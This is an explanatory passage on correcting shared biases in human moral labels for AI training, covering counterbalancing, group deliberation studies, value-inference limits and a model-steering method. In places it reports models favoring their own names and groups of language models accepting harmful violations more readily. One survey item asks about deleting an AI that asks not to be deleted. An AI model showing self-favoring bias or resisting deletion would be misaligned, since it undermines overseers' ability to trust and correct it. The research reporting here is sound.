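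*Truth or Tribe* (2026) cites other findings of human-like group bias in models, but notes that these findings come mainly from limited, static scenarios. In moral dilemmas about protected groups, models sometimes favor a different side than human favoritism would predict. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models and found significant preferences in all of them, with open-source models leaning more strongly toward marginalized groups.

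Models can also favor themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated their own names with good words and competitors' names with bad ones. When accessed without the usual introductory instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly identified themselves as Claude 2.0. Once the researchers told them their true identities, large preferences for their own names returned. Raters cannot have taught this by favoring their own group, because raters are not language models. The models may have learned from human writing that people speak well of themselves, and applied the pattern to whatever name they were given.

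## Ways of correcting shared biases

A developer can't correct a shared bias from the labels alone, so every remedy depends on outside knowledge. Counterbalancing, which means presenting each frame, order or wording equally often, requires the least, because the developer only needs a list of features that should not affect the verdict. Subtracting the bias requires the most, because the developer has to know how far the ratings are from the right answer.

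### Counterbalancing

In the disease problem, support for the sure program was 72% when the description gave the number of lives saved and 22% when it gave the number of deaths. If half the raters read each description, average support is (72 + 22)/2, or 47%. This average weights the two descriptions equally, so it no longer depends on which one the developer wrote first.

But 47% is not necessarily correct. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the biases under the two descriptions, the average is

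$$\theta + \frac{b_1+b_2}{2}$$

which equals the reference value $\theta$ only if the biases are equal in size and opposite in direction. The experiment shows that $b_1 - b_2$ is 50 points and reveals nothing about $b_1 + b_2$. If error-free raters would support the sure program 70% of the time, the first description was almost right and the average is 23 points too low. The case for the midpoint is that it limits the damage. As long as the right figure lies somewhere between 22% and 72%, the midpoint is at most 25 points off, while either description alone could be off by 50.

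The midpoint also depends on which versions the developer includes. Suppose a third description, giving both the survivors and the deaths, gets 60% support. The average of all three is 51%, so the majority vote of a large enough crowd would switch from the gamble to the sure program. Nobody can list every equivalent way of describing an epidemic, and there is no obvious reason to weight them equally.

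After counterbalancing the raters, a developer who trains a model on their votes has to pool the votes and attach the 47% average to both descriptions, so that training penalizes the model for treating them differently. If each description keeps its own votes, the model will learn 72% for one and 22% for the other.

Researchers who test models use the same method. Huang varied the answer word, its position and the direction of the question independently. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its 24,070 test cases with a copy that has the two options swapped.

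Averaging answers across two versions of a question doesn't correct a bias in how raters respond to the number of victims. A developer could show half the raters 2,000 dying birds and the other half 200,000, but the average of their answers would not be a label for either case. The suspected error is that the two groups' answers differ too little, and correcting it requires a view about how much they should differ.

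Partiality raises a similar problem. Averaging the verdicts on a parent who saves their own child and a parent who saves a stranger's child would treat the relationship as irrelevant, but defenders of special obligations think it matters. That objection does not apply to balancing the raters who judge a quarrel between strangers.

### Changing the question

Showing raters two cases side by side helps them evaluate numbers they can't judge in isolation. But it encourages them to treat the cases alike, which is a mistake if the cases differ morally. The developer's choice of which cases to compare can also influence their judgments.

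Other aids to judgment shift verdicts in a particular direction. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) reviews experiments on dilemmas in which harming one person benefits a larger number. People more often accepted the harm for the sake of the better overall outcome (a utilitarian judgment) when researchers displayed the ratio of people killed to people saved, asked them to think analytically, or gave them mathematical puzzles beforehand. They accepted it less often when they had to do a second mental task at the same time and, in some studies, when they were under time pressure.

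These aids may let people reason properly about the numbers. Alternatively, people may take a displayed ratio or a page of mathematics as a sign that the experimenter wants a calculation. Choosing between these interpretations requires a view about whether the numbers should determine the judgment. A ratio can also hide the scale of a disaster, since killing one person to save five has the same ratio as killing 100 to save 500.

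Asking raters to imagine themselves in a situation, so that they take it seriously, brings in self-interest. In *Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments*, both healthcare students and other students agreed more with sacrificing a minority when they imagined belonging to the majority that would benefit than when they imagined belonging to the minority or to neither group. The study suggests that people can present a choice that benefits themselves as concern for the greater number.

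Asking raters about reasons instead of verdicts, as Dabbagh did, makes some answers more stable, but someone still has to decide how much weight each reason gets. If the developer sets those weights, the developer's own biases replace the raters'. Asking raters for general principles avoids this problem only if the principles are stable, and the order in which cases are presented has sometimes affected the principles that even philosophers endorse.

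### Changing the raters

Recruiting a wider range of raters works for biases that run in opposite directions in different people, such as own-group favoritism. It would do little about the framing effect in the disease problem, which hardly varied between populations. Philosophers still showed order effects despite their expertise and reflection, and teaching people about the identifiable victim effect reduced gifts to Rokia, the named victim, without increasing gifts to anyone else.

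Discussion is more promising than averaging because raters can exchange reasons as well as verdicts. A rater who has read that a program saves 200 of 600 people might point out that 400 will die, and the group would then have both descriptions.

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) tested group discussion with audiences at two conferences. The main analysis covers 1,096 groups of three in Buenos Aires and 194 in Vancouver. Participants first privately rated the acceptability of an action from 0 to 10 and stated how confident they were. Each group then had two minutes to discuss the action and write down a rating that all three accepted, or an X if they could not agree. In Buenos Aires, participants also gave a second private rating. The published statistics imply that about 73% of the Buenos Aires discussions ended in agreement.

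| Action (Buenos Aires) | Mean private rating before | Mean group rating | Mean private rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have consensual, protected sex once | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Parents smother a crying baby to save the family from soldiers | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| A couple has an abortion in the 20th week | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Researchers delete an AI that asks them not to | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

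The average private rating moved by less than a point in every case, although many individuals moved further. Among people with extreme views, 45.5% changed their minds after a discussion, compared with 12.8% in a control experiment where people rated the cases twice without discussing them. The groups' average rating moved away from the middle of the scale in 41.1% of discussions and toward it in 42.5%, so discussion did not reliably make groups more moderate.

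Groups agreed more often when the two people at the extremes were unsure and the person in between was confident. That middle person also had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and think they act as mediators.

If groups reach agreement by averaging their members' private ratings or adopting the middle member's view, their agreement is poor evidence that they have removed a shared bias. A weighted average of three private ratings still contains the whole shared bias, whatever the weights. Adopting the middle member's view can even strengthen a common leaning. If 60% of people lean one way, the middle member of a random group of three leans that way about 65% of the time.

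Participants also became more confident after talking, by an average of 0.52 points on a 10-point scale if their group had agreed and 0.21 points if it had not. Since confidence rose even in groups that had not agreed, a developer shouldn't treat confidence after a discussion as a sign of accuracy. The developer also shouldn't count three people who have just talked as three independent raters. If their errors now correlate at 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1.5 independent raters.

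### When groups reach a different verdict

Discussion can also shift verdicts in one direction. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) asked people in groups of four or five to judge whether choices in moral dilemmas were morally acceptable, first privately, then together, then privately again. In one dilemma, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but ignores it so that a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs can go ahead.

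In both experiments, one face to face and one online, the groups' joint verdicts were more utilitarian than their members' private ones. The discussions did not change the private judgments. In the thesis that includes the study, Keshmirian concludes that people consented to group verdicts they did not necessarily accept. A developer who collected the joint verdicts would therefore get different labels from one who asked the same people privately a few minutes later.

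The online experiment also measured anxiety, which fell during and after the discussions. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that being in a group makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a moral rule. But *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, a later study, used a statistical model to separate three possible causes and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less sensitive to moral norms and no less averse to action. This fits better with the idea that discussion draws attention to outcomes, although some psychologists doubt that such models can separate the causes cleanly.

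Neither explanation settles whether the groups judged better. Reducing anxiety corrects an error if the anxiety kept people from seeing that an act was justified, but creates one if it was a sound warning against wronging someone. Replacing the people with language models doesn't avoid the problem. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six models, alone and in groups of two or three, in which discussion again increased acceptance of harmful violations, apparently by a different mechanism.

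A better test of whether discussion reduces framing effects would randomly give some groups one description of a case and other groups an equivalent description. If discussion does reduce them, the two sets of groups should differ less in their judgments after talking than before. Neither Navajas and colleagues nor Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami did this, so their results don't show whether it does.

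### Subtracting the bias

A developer cannot tell from the ratings alone how much of them is due to bias. If the developer knew that a certain wording added five points to every rating, they could correct for it by subtracting five points.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this problem. They describe a person's behavior $\pi$ as the product of values $R$ and a planner $G$, which turns values into actions and contains all the person's biases:

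$$\pi = G(R)$$

Even an AI that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can't work out the person's values, $R$, because for any values there is some planner that would turn them into that behavior. For example, the person might be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what they do. They might have no values and act as they do regardless. Or they might have the opposite of the values we would attribute to them and be systematically bad at pursuing them. More observations of the person's behavior can't help, since the AI already knows all of it.

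Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce both the planner and the values. The first two explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behavior, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The third uses a reversed planner, $-G$, which does with any values what $G$ would do with their opposites. Then

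$$(-G)(-R)=G(R)=\pi$$

so reversing both parts predicts the same behavior and makes the program only slightly longer. A preference for simplicity can't tell a person's values from their exact opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the explanation most of us would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones. It has to describe each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

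A poker game illustrates how opposite motives can explain the same choice. Alice has a strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will. Reading the procedure in her head might show whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we already knew what its parts stood for.

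People judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as reasonable behavior, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Developers who correct labels need such assumptions too. One is that wording is irrelevant. Another is that two descriptions bias judgments by equal amounts in opposite directions, which justifies using the midpoint. If developers instead assume that people judge correctly after seeing both descriptions and thinking them over, they can use those verdicts as the standard and measure how far the other labels depart from it.

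Asking people which assumptions to use brings back some of the original difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

Even with a trusted standard, an average correction can be wrong for a particular case. Suppose a type of wording adds 5 points to labels on average, with a standard deviation of 6 across cases. Subtracting 5 from every label reduces the root-mean-square error due to the bias from √(5² + 6²) ≈ 7.8 points to 6. But if the effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them are below 2.5 points, and the correction makes those labels less accurate.

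### Correcting the model instead of the labels

Developers can also make a trained model less sensitive to framing without changing the labels. Hwang and colleagues tested models on moral dilemmas, patient triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote each case to emphasize a particular value, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make an option more vivid. They usually framed the case against the model's original choice, then counted how often the choice changed.

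Their method, VALIGN, starts with an instruction to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to judge by core values. It then alters the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers record the activity when the model answers a question about its values and add a multiple of the resulting pattern, $w$, to $h$. They also find the four patterns, $v_1$ to $v_4$, that best capture how the activity changes when a case stresses timing or vividness, and remove them:

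$$h' = (h+\alpha w) - \sum_{i=1}^{4}\big[(h+\alpha w)\cdot v_i\big]\,v_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push toward the model's stated values.

| Model | Choices changed by framing | With VALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 32.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 86.1% | 38.2% |

Hwang and colleagues found that telling the three smaller models to be objective raised the rate of changed choices to between 51% and 53%. With two options, random answers would change about half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers rather than made the models more sensitive to framing.

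Some of the improvement may not be a reduction in framing effects. Paraphrases with no deliberate framing changed between 11% and 23% of the smaller models' choices on average, depending on the model and the part of the text. Making an option more vivid had no larger effect than a paraphrase. The larger Llama improved most, but framing still reversed more than a third of its choices.

Some of the rewritten cases may also differ from the originals in morally relevant ways. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Hwang and colleagues treat these as descriptions of the same facts, but a reasonable judge might not. Immediate danger can also be a good reason to treat a patient first, so a model that ignored all language about urgency could miss something important. In practice, accuracy on the medical cases rose slightly or moderately in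 all three smaller models.

VALIGN makes a model's choices more consistent by tying them to the model's self-reported values, which may include biases learned from raters. More consistent choices are also not necessarily more accurate. On the role-conflict cases, which have an answer key, VALIGN raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 16.5 percentage points, but lowered Llama's by 5 to 14 points and Mistral's by up to 18.8 points.
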